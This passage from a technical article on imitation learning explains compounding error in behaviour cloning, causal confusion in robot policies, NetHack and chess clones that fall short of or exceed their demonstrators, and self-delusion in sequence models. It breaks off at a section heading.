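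Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which a clone's error is about ε on the recorded states but at least about 1.05^T · ε, up to a ceiling, when the clone is in control for T steps. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre could grow about 130-fold, to 1.3 millimetres, after 100 steps and about 17,000-fold, to 17 centimetres, after 200.

This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning disturbances die out both when nobody steers and when the demonstrator steers. It happens because the learner does not know how the system responds to its commands. The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the recordings. Steering that stabilises one destabilises the other, so any policy the clone learns will fail on one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

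The exponential result assumes that the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and that the clone's action is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most random noise with the same distribution in every state. It also applies to offline reinforcement learning. It does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks, both of which reduced the error in simulation. This demonstrator had only one strategy, so these methods are useful for more than keeping two strategies apart.

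Plain cloning also regains a guarantee against exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the demonstrator stabilises the system. This result is the closest formal support for recording demonstrators as they recover from mistakes. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

These are worst cases, and ordinary robots may behave much better. Foster and colleagues' walking robot has continuous actions, and its clone's shortfall stayed flat. The results also don't directly cover an operator with shaky hands. The shaking would widen the range of recorded states, which helps, but it would also add noise to the recorded actions, and the theorems do not show which effect is larger.

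| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost | Does it cover random slips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate on the demonstrator's states | εT² | Yes, but loosely |
| DAgger | Demonstrator on call; mistakes are recoverable | uεT | Yes, but loosely |
| Foster and colleagues, consistent demonstrator | Log loss, representable policy, shared parameters | T/n with a reward at every step | No |
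| Foster and colleagues, noisy demonstrator | The same | T/√n at worst | Yes |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, simple clone | 1.05^T · ε in constructed cases | Not directly |

The bounds with a fixed ε are loose for noisy demonstrators because even a perfect clone slips at different moments than its demonstrator. If each slips on 5% of steps, they would disagree on nearly 10% of steps even though their policies are identical.

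### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can predict recorded actions accurately and still drive badly. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 49 steps and moves off on the 50th. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts 98% of these actions correctly and does equally well on recordings held back for testing. But a car that drives by this rule never moves off once it has stopped.

A behaviour-cloned agent can do worse than its demonstrators because of causal confusion, in which it relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described the problem. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper for the finding that such policies predict well on both training and held-out data but perform far worse than the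 demonstrator, even in Atari games.

Causal confusion differs from missing information because the observation contains what the clone needs to choose the right action. The clone could learn to use the traffic light, but most of the demonstrated actions are easier to predict from the previous action. Hiding past actions from the model does not work in every case, because the cart that started mid-corridor needed them to stick to its plan.

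In robots, the misleading cue can be the whole scene. People often record a robot dataset by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it, so a picture of a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. The information that an instruction ℓ can add about the action a, given the image v, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is zero when each scene has one task, and one bit when a scene has two equally likely tasks. With one task per scene, the model can therefore fit the training data without using the instruction.

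*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot policy trained without instructions with the same kind of model trained with them. The comparison used two simulated benchmarks, with 24 tasks from RoboCasa and the four parts of LIBERO.

| Test | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
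| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Several tasks in LIBERO Goal, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, share the same arrangement of objects. The policy without instructions nearly always failed there.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore language. The RoboCasa result alone does not establish this, because the model that scored 44.6% was given no instructions. It shows that the images are almost enough to do these tasks, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a robot follows instructions. The model trained with instructions may or may not have used them in RoboCasa, but it must have used them in LIBERO Goal to reach 97.4%. A more direct test would be to give the trained model an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene and see which task it carries out.

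The training loss also didn't reveal the problem. On two real-robot datasets, the policy trained without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained with them. When Lian and colleagues ran the policy without instructions in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training scenes, it succeeded almost 0% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its internal representation of the action helps to predict the instruction. This raised success in SimplerEnv to 66.5%, from 55.2% for an ordinary model trained with instructions. The gain is indirect evidence that the ordinary model was underusing the instructions.

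Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, explicitly treat the same problem as causal confusion. Their method estimates the movement the robot would make without an instruction, then strengthens the part of its planned movement that points in a different direction. Average success rose only from 96.9% to 98.5% on the standard LIBERO tests, but they report a gain of 52.3 percentage points on real-robot tasks outside the training conditions. Standard tests may barely measure the problem because they resemble the training data so closely.

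A dataset that records only one task per scene is flawed in its choice of what to record, even if every demonstration in it is flawless. Recording several tasks in each scene would correct this, but adding more demonstrations of one task per scene would not.

### NetHack clones and the program they imitate

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for every game and hides most of the map. AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge. It is a convenient demonstrator because researchers can record as many of its games as they like, and all the data come from one set of rules. But it averages only around 10,000 points, while Tuyls and colleagues put the average human score at about 127,000.

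Networks trained to imitate the NetHack bot AutoAscend have scored much lower than the bot itself. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded about 3 billion of AutoAscend's moves and trained several networks on them, each for 48 hours on one GPU. AutoAscend averaged 8,556 points across all the game's character roles. A recurrent network averaged 658, and a network combining recurrent and transformer components averaged 1,318, or 15% of AutoAscend's score.

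Piterbarg and colleagues also labelled each move with the AutoAscend strategy that produced it, such as fighting or exploring. Learning to predict the strategy before the move raised the recurrent network's score to 931 but lowered the larger model's to 1,151. Scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the dataset approached 100,000 games. Doubling the size of the transformer model made it worse.

Tuyls and colleagues got much further with more computation. They extended the dataset to 55 billion moves and chose the model size to suit the amount of data. Their best clone scored 7,784 as a human monk, one of the stronger starting characters for AutoAscend, which averages 17,274 in that role. An earlier transformer clone had scored 1,974, so the new one closed about 38% of the gap between that score and AutoAscend's. Scale may not explain all of the improvement, since the models also differed in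 design. Another earlier clone, which started from a pretrained language model, had already reached 4,504.

The trend that Tuyls and colleagues fitted to their results levels off well below AutoAscend's score. In seven of eight Atari games, by contrast, their clones matched the demonstrator. An Atari screen shows nearly everything that matters, whereas AutoAscend keeps track of what happened earlier in the game and checks its inventory. Giving the clone a longer history, up to 4,096 steps, reduced its prediction loss considerably, as did showing it the inventory. These tests did not measure the game score, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from missing information.

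Game length probably contributes too, since a single mistake in NetHack can be fatal. The median AutoAscend game lasts about 28,000 moves, so a clone that departed from the program once every 1,000 moves would do so about 28 times.

Practice in the game itself helps a clone improve. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes training a NetHack clone further with reinforcement learning while using AutoAscend's games to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Tuyls and colleagues list a score of 10,588 for a clone with such additional training, still about 6,700 points below AutoAscend's score.

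NetHack remained far from solved in September 2026. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that had not trained on AutoAscend's games. The best of them, GPT-5, reached the fourth of more than 50 dungeon levels in 3% of games when it chose every basic command itself. It reached that level in 84% of games when it could call ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Each routine replaces many separate commands with one decision, so the agent has fewer chances to go wrong.

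## When an agent does better than its demonstrators

The NetHack clones scored far below the program they imitated, but some chess clones play better than every person whose games they trained on. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. A clone π̂ transcends its demonstrators π₁ to π_k when its expected reward is higher than that of the best of them:

R(π̂) > max R(πᵢ)

To transcend, a clone must do more than beat the average demonstrator. A clone that transcends may still do worse than some demonstrators in some situations, because the rewards are averaged over a set of test situations.

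Proposition 1 rules out transcendence for an agent that samples from the cloned policy unchanged, if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the data in every state. For transcendence to be possible, the agent must choose its actions in some other way, or some demonstrators must be more likely than others to supply the data in some states.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

The sampling temperature τ sets how strongly an agent favours likely actions:

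π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b | s)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches 0, the agent always takes the most likely action. An ideal clone's probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies, so the most likely action is the one with the most votes. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs is slightly different but has the same limit.)

Suppose a group of people teach a robot to sort parcels into five bins. For most parcels, each person picks the right bin 60% of the time and each of the four wrong bins 10% of the time. A few parcels have a misleading label, and 55% of the people always put these in the same wrong bin, while the other 45% always get them right.

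| Temperature | Ordinary parcels sorted correctly | Misleading parcels sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 31% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At low temperature, the robot makes none of the scattered errors but makes the shared error on every misleading parcel. It can still do better overall than the best demonstrators, who are right on 60% of ordinary parcels and all of the misleading ones. A robot that always takes the most likely action beats them as long as fewer than about 29% of the parcels are misleading.

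A majority of correct demonstrators is neither necessary nor sufficient for the most common action to be correct. A right action chosen by only 20% of demonstrators can still be the most common if the rest are spread over enough different wrong actions. When several actions are equally good, correct demonstrators may split among them and leave a wrong action as the most common. If 60% of chess players choose sound moves but divide evenly among five of them, each sound move gets 12%, and a blunder chosen by the other 40% is the most common move.

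Zhang and colleagues prove that low enough temperatures produce transcendence exactly when an agent that always takes the most likely action would beat the best demonstrator. They then show that this condition holds in two simple cases, one of which is the expert from the first section who acts at random with probability ρ. Random choices favour no particular action, so the best action is always the most likely, however large ρ is. In practice the amount of data matters. With ten legal moves and ρ = 0.95, the expert plays the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 9.5%, so it would take several hundred recordings of the same position before the best move was reliably the most frequent.

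In the other case, each of several demonstrators is perfect in a different part of the task and acts at random in the rest. With three demonstrators and ten possible actions, they choose the right action an average of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40% of the time in every part, and each wrong action about 7% of the time. If the three parts are equally common, each demonstrator is right 40% of the time overall, while the low-temperature clone is always right. The clone can outperform every demonstrator only if the test includes at least two of the parts, because each part has a demonstrator who is already perfect in it.

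The clone of Ann and Ben, who sorted glass and plastic, shows how much the score depends on how a clone chooses between bins. When they recorded equal shares of each material, their clone scored 0.65 by sampling. It would score 1 if it always chose the likelier bin. But when each of them mostly recorded the material they were worse at, the clone gave the right bin for glass a probability of only 0.45. Always choosing the likelier bin would then put every glass object in the wrong bin and score 0.50.

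### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500 respectively. A player's rating rises when they win and falls when they lose. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% of the available points. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the mean rating on Lichess was 1525 and only 5% of players were below 1000, so the first model learned from some of the weakest players on the site.

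The models trained on games written out as text, one character at a time. They received no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. To measure its strength, each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures they lost their advantage over those players, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data at any temperature.

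To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played at a temperature of 0.001. In every position, they also sampled 100 moves at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low-temperature moves gave a better chance on average than the moves sampled at a temperature of 1, just under 40% compared with 37.8%, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, and in some it was more than 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders, which a vote among them removes.

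The vote did not make the model an excellent player. It chose Stockfish's preferred move in 30% of positions, up from 23% at a temperature of 1. In most positions, the most popular move among weak players is not the best one, but it is less often a serious mistake than a move sampled at a temperature of 1.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) later measured how much unlikely moves hurt the play of stronger chess models that do not imitate people. Among models that sampled their moves, those that concentrated more probability on a few moves played better. The sampling models' ratings spanned about 670 points, whereas the ratings of models that always took their top move spanned only about 30. The models evidently differed much less in which moves they favoured most than in how often they played bad ones.

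### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. If so, the errors that better players still make would be ones that many of them share.

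As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. They divided the entropy of the moves by its maximum for that number of legal moves, so 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. The average fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

The measure covers only openings, the start of the middle game and some endgames, because most positions after about move 16 occur only once. This leaves out many of the positions in which games are decided. The measure also doesn't distinguish disagreement between two good moves from scattered blunders. And lower entropy may simply mean that better players find the right move more often.

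A simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500 on human games. That would explain why all three models ended up around there. Training larger networks on the same three datasets would help show whether the limit comes from the data or the network.

The missing repetition also affects the theory, because a position that nobody in the data has reached has no recorded votes to count. The most likely move is then the network's estimate of what players would do, based on similar positions. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and the models' ratings suggest that the estimate is often good enough.

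### Evidence from other chess clones

An earlier example is Maia, a family of networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained to predict human chess moves. Each version learned from players within a 100-point rating band and always plays the move it predicts as most likely. Zhang and colleagues report that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500, and that this inspired their study.

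*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing against Maia to playing against a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. But the paper also reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would have made the same blunder in those positions. In one example, the versions trained on weaker players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move that people stop playing at a rating of around 1500.

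A post on the Lichess forum page *Maia public website* quotes the team's more general argument. If weak players mixed good moves with random blunders, nobody could train a model to predict a particular level of weak play, because random blunders are unpredictable. Maia does predict it, so some of these players' errors must be systematic. The single noisy expert is therefore only a partial model of human chess, and a low-temperature clone should play better than weak players but still not be a strong player.

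More recent work is consistent with this. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) trained a model of human play on 117 million Lichess games. Giving the model the last 20 moves and the clock state, as well as the board, raised its accuracy in predicting human moves by 7.6 percentage points, with gains at every skill level, including the lowest. Some choices that look random from the board alone are therefore predictable, though the result does not show how many of them are blunders.

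The gain shrinks against strong players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie, a larger network with 355 million parameters, on 91 million human games and tested it against people on Lichess. Allie takes a rating as an input and imitates players at that level. Against opponents rated 2500, it was imitating players of about the same rating. The version that sampled its moves at a temperature of 1 performed like a player rated 2136, and the version that always took the top move performed like one rated 2260. Always taking the top move therefore recovered roughly a third of the shortfall, and the clone was still well below its demonstrators.

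Allie nearly matched these opponents, with a performance of 2528, once it could examine possible continuations before moving. It used its own predictions to do so and searched longer where a person would think longer. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that answers at once seems unable to reproduce all of that calculation. A clone therefore transcends its demonstrators only if the vote removes more of their errors than the clone adds of its own. This is evidently the case for weak chess players but not for experts, whose clones add more errors than the vote removes. The same problem may also partly explain why the model trained on players below 1500 did not improve.

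### Specialists who record what they know

Abreu and colleagues extend the theory to demonstrators who differ in what they record, and distinguish three routes to transcendence. In denoising, all the demonstrators cover the same ground, and correct demonstrations outnumber each of their scattered errors. In selection, each demonstrator records more of what they are good at. In generalisation, the model combines knowledge from several demonstrators to handle a case that none of them could.

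Selection can work even when the agent samples at a temperature of 1, because it drops the assumption of equal shares behind Proposition 1. Let r_A(s) and r_B(s) be the expected rewards of demonstrators A and B in state s, and let g_A(s) and g_B(s) be the shares of the recordings of that state that come from each. If the clone outdoes both of them, then

E[(r_A(s) − r_B(s)) · (g_A(s) − g_B(s))] > 0

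Here E is the average over the test states. For the inequality to hold, the better demonstrator in a state must, on average, also supply more of that state's recordings. The proof adds two conditions, one for beating A and one for beating B. Their sum can be positive even when one condition fails, so the inequality is necessary for transcendence but not sufficient, as the example of Ann and Ben shows.

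| Share of each material recorded by the better sorter | Left-hand side of the inequality | Clone's score when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.65 |
| 55% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 62.5% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.81 |

At 55% the inequality holds, but the clone is still worse than Ann, who scores 0.70. The clone beats her only if she and Ben each record more than 62.5% of the material they sort better.

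Selection can also correct a shared error. Suppose the 45% of people who understand the misleading parcels each record twice as many of them as the others do. They then supply 90 out of every 145 recordings, or 62%, so the right bin becomes the majority choice. This can help when data comes from a mixed group, since people often do more of what they are good at. But beginners can also be overrepresented, for instance when a company gives them extra practice on the tasks they find hardest and records all of it.

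Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with language models and an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short texts about the entities, and models trained on these texts then completed sentences about the facts. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

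The experiment's design favoured voting. About 20 of the 100 experts knew any given fact, and the rest chose their errors independently from many alternatives, so a wrong answer rarely got many votes. People who have read the same misleading textbook would not make independent errors.

In the selection experiment, experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more about the areas they knew. With enough experts, models reached nearly perfect accuracy. However, the experts were highly specialised. An expert wrote down a fact with probability αs + (1 − α), where s is the expert's accuracy in that area, and the researchers varied α only between 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, experts write nothing about areas in which they know nothing. Even at α = 0.8, they write down a fact from such an area only a fifth as often as one from an area they know perfectly, and few people are that reticent about subjects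 they don't know.

### When actions are continuous

Votes are easy to count when the actions are chess moves, but two robot operators almost never move an arm to exactly the same point. Averaging can replace voting when the operators' errors are small and scatter around one good position. A policy trained on squared error then learns the average position and leaves out most of the shaking.

When demonstrators use several strategies, the most likely action may not come from the most common strategy. Suppose 60% of operators grasp a mug by its handle, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in where they grip. The other 40% mistakenly grasp it by the rim, with a standard deviation of only 1 centimetre. The peak height of each bell curve is proportional to the share of operators it represents divided by its standard deviation, so the rim's peak is twice as high as the handle's. An agent that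 always picks the most likely point will grasp the rim.

More generally, sharpening a mixture of well-separated bell curves with weights w and standard deviations σ changes the share of each curve in proportion to

w^(1/τ) · σ^(1 − 1/τ)

The share of handle grasps drops from 60% to 43% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 16% at 0.25. Low temperature favours consistency as well as popularity, so a minority with a rigid bad habit can outweigh a majority of skilled but flexible operators. Dividing the range into small bins does not help, because it spreads the majority's actions over more bins.

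A policy that outputs several weighted bell curves can avoid this problem. The agent can choose the curve with the largest weight, which here is the one at the handle, and move to its centre, so the vote is between strategies rather than points. A diffusion policy doesn't output these weights, so there is no equally simple way to vote between its strategies.

### When tasks have many steps

Removing slips can greatly raise the completion rate on long tasks. A demonstrator who makes a fatal slip on 1% of steps completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. A clone that always takes the most likely action could complete all of them if it makes no mistakes of its own.

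Low temperature can also stop an agent from switching between plans. In the corridor with an exit at each end, suppose 55% of the recorded steps at every point go left. A clone that samples takes about 23 steps on average to get out, while one that always takes the more likely step reaches the left exit in five.

But choosing the most common action at every step does not always produce a good sequence of actions. Suppose 40% of demonstrators take the left door of a building and follow the only route behind it, which leads to the goal. The other 60% take the right door and split evenly among three corridors, only one of which leads to the goal.

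| How the clone chooses | Takes the left door | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Samples each step at temperature 0.5 | 31% | 54% |
| Takes the most likely action at each step | 0% | 33% |
| Samples whole routes, with probabilities squared | 57% | 71% |
| Takes the most likely whole route | 100% | 100% |

Here low temperature makes the clone worse than the average demonstrator. The right door is the most common first choice because three different routes go through it, but two of them fail. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature at each step is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature adjusts the probabilities of the next tokens without taking into account the answers they lead to.

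Karan and Du sampled approximately from the sharpened distribution over whole answers, which brought language models close to the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions without further training. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation. They found that such samplers do not really reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that generating many answers and keeping the most probable ones gives most of the benefit. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, the models did better than ordinary low-temperature sampling only where the original model already suited the task reasonably well.

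That condition resembles the one for voting on single actions. Sharpening over whole routes helps in the building because the most common complete route is a good one. If the 40% who took the left door had all followed the same route to a dead end, sharpening would lead the clone there every time. Unlike a language model answering a question, a robot or game-playing agent also cannot compare complete trajectories in advance unless it can predict how its surroundings or opponent will respond.

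### Whether a better clone does anything new

Zhang and colleagues state that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. The formula for temperature supports them. If no demonstrator ever takes an action, an ideal clone gives it a probability of zero, and raising zero to any positive power leaves it at zero. Changing the temperature can therefore only shift probability among actions that at least one demonstrator took.

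A clone may still play a better complete game than any in its data, even if it never discovers a new move. Someone who finds the right move 60% of the time will find ten in a row about 0.6% of the time, whereas a clone that always picks the demonstrators' most common move will find all ten every time, as long as that move is the right one at each step. This could matter considerably in practice for an agent that has to act over many steps.

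Generalisation goes further, because the right answer may be one that no demonstrator could have given. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, one expert might know where a person died and another might know who governs that place. The model had to identify who governs the place where the person died. A language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy based on which entities commonly occur with a relation. The model had learned nearly all of the separate facts but often failed to combine them. Wording the texts about single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%.

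Accuracy rose much more, to above 60%, when the model wrote down the intermediate step, naming first the place and then the person who governs it. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, since at least one expert knows the answer to each half of the question. The closest counterpart for an agent is stitching, in which it joins the good parts of different trajectories. In both cases the pieces come from the demonstrators, and the researchers say their taxonomy does not cover discovering skills that nobody in the data has.

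## How a sequence model infers whom it is imitating

Proposition 1 describes a clone that chooses each action from the current state alone. A sequence model also uses the earlier moves of the episode, which carry information about who made them. Someone who has just left a queen to be captured is probably a weak player, so an accurate model of human chess should predict more blunders from the same person. That inference is correct when the model predicts other people's games. But when the model itself plays, the blunders in its history are its own, and the same inference can make it play worse.

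### Weighting the demonstrators

Let h be the history so far and π_d the policy of demonstrator d. The best possible prediction of the next action averages the demonstrators' policies, weighted by how probable each demonstrator is given the history:

P(a | h) = Σ_d P(d | h) · π_d(a | h)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(d | h) ∝ P(d) · Π_t π_d(a_t | h_t)

P(d) is the demonstrator's share of the data, and the product runs over the actions so far, each given the history before it. The opponent's replies drop out if they depend only on the board and not on who is playing. A transformer with the lowest possible behaviour-cloning loss has to make the same predictions as this calculation, even though nobody programs the calculation into it.

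Suppose two chess players each supply half of the data. In any position, the strong player blunders 2% of the time and the weak one 20%.

| Moves so far | Probability of the weak player | Predicted chance of a blunder next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11% |
| One blunder | 91% | 18% |
| Ten sound moves | 12% | 4% |
| Ten sound moves, then one blunder | 57% | 12% |

A blunder is ten times as likely from the weak player, so one blunder raises the odds that the demonstrator is the weak player tenfold. A sound move is only slightly more likely from the strong player, so more than eleven sound moves are needed to cancel one blunder.

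An agent that samples from exactly these predictions plays half of its games like the strong player and half like the weak one, because multiplying its predictions for every move gives the probability of the whole game in the data. It plays no worse on average, still blundering on 11% of moves, but the blunders are concentrated in some games. The same mechanism keeps the cart heading for one exit once it has set off.

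An agent can drift towards imitating the weak player if it makes errors that its demonstrators did not. Suppose the network also spoils 10% of its sound moves. While imitating the strong player, it blunders on 11.8% of moves, or about one in eight. Any rate above one in twelve shifts the weights towards the weak player, so in a long enough game the agent ends up imitating the weak player and blundering on 28% of moves, compared with 20% if the weights had stayed equal. This is a form of compounding error, but it occurs even in familiar positions, because the agent's own errors change which demonstrator the model predicts.

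Low temperature helps in a second way. Both players usually choose sound moves, so an agent that always takes the most likely move builds up a history of sound moves, which shifts the weights towards the strong player.

### Actions as interventions

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term self-delusion for the error a model makes when it treats its own actions as evidence about something it cannot observe. In their smallest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings that leave out this knowledge opens each box with probability 0.5. But every box the expert opened contained the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it predicts the prize with certainty.

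When the agent has to choose repeatedly, it can get stuck. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is the best, the probability that the expert would pull it and win nothing is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If any other arm is the best, that probability is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. So despite the loss, the calculated probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%.

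The agent chose the arm without knowing which was best, so its choice cannot reveal the answer. Only the result can. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the agent's own action as an intervention, written do(a), and leave its probability out of the update. For a hidden fact θ and a result o, the two calculations are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

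With the second formula, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 20% to 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each formula. The agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the runs with the first formula, but was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs with the second.

For the two chess players, this rule would keep the weights at 50%, since only the agent's own moves are evidence of which player it resembles. That prevents the slide towards the weak player but leaves the agent an even blend of the two. In the corridor, the rule would do harm because the cart would ignore its own first step and start switching between exits again. An agent should learn facts about the world, such as where a prize is, only from results, but it should remember a plan it has started on, such as which exit to head for.

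Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching to train an agent that follows the second formula. The agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. The agent trains on that answer with the usual behaviour-cloning loss. DAgger collects similar labels, but its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion persists however large the model and dataset are, but it matters little when the observations reveal the hidden fact.

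Ortega and colleagues left open how to do this with recordings alone. Once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from an episode in which the hidden fact was different. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) identifies the settings in which a learner can find the right policy without asking the expert, and gives an algorithm that found it in a slot-machine problem and several other tests. It also shows that the problem is worse when the environment is very random or the expert's choices are nearly deterministic.

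Another remedy is to retrain the agent on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, and the other five varied in a way that only the experts knew. The model learned to predict success after its own guesses, as if an expert had made them. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures marked, cut the researchers' measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the experts' information about the five varying switches.

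Douglas and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses as though a weaker player will make its later moves. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two-thirds of winners started with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked for a winning game therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always choose diamonds after that. Each round of retraining on its own wins raises that share, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play if the initial policy tries every action.

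### How Gato used a demonstration as a prompt

Scott Reed, a co-author of *Shaking the foundations*, also led the work on Gato, and his team considered self-delusion when designing it. Many of Gato's tasks look alike, and the model receives no label that identifies the task. If it had to infer the task from its own first actions, it might continue with the wrong one. Reed and colleagues therefore began 25% of training sequences with part of another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. At run time, the agent starts with up to 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. They say this reduces self-delusion because the demonstration identifies the task, which the agent would otherwise infer from its own behaviour.

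In principle, the model can infer the demonstrator's skill, as well as the task, from the prompt. But skill varied less in Gato's data than in most large collections, because Reed and colleagues kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. The demonstrators were mainly reinforcement-learning agents recorded while they were still learning, and this filter left few weak ones for the model to identify.

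In some tasks, the prompt also soon drops out of the context. An image can take more than a hundred tokens, so the 1,024-token context holds at most about ten steps of these tasks. The model then relies mostly on its own earlier behaviour, although a memory mechanism added at run time may retain some of the prompt. Early experiments with different kinds of prompt gave very similar results, and in unfamiliar environments a prompt did not significantly improve performance. These results are little evidence that the prompt improved the quality of Gato's play, though the reasoning behind it is sound.

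Gato's scores from 2022 are now of historical interest. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert 100%, it exceeded 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it exceeded 50% on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. In the DM Control Suite, where it controlled simulated bodies, it exceeded 50% on 21 of 30 tasks and 80% on 18. It scored above 80% on nearly all levels of BabyAI, a game of following instructions on a grid. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, though the agents that supplied the data still played better.

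Because of the filter, a perfect clone should have scored roughly 80% or more everywhere, so weak demonstrations are unlikely to explain Gato's scores below 50%. Part of the shortfall probably came from the network's size, since a version with the same number of parameters that trained only on Atari reached the average human score in 44 games.

### A chess model after random opening moves

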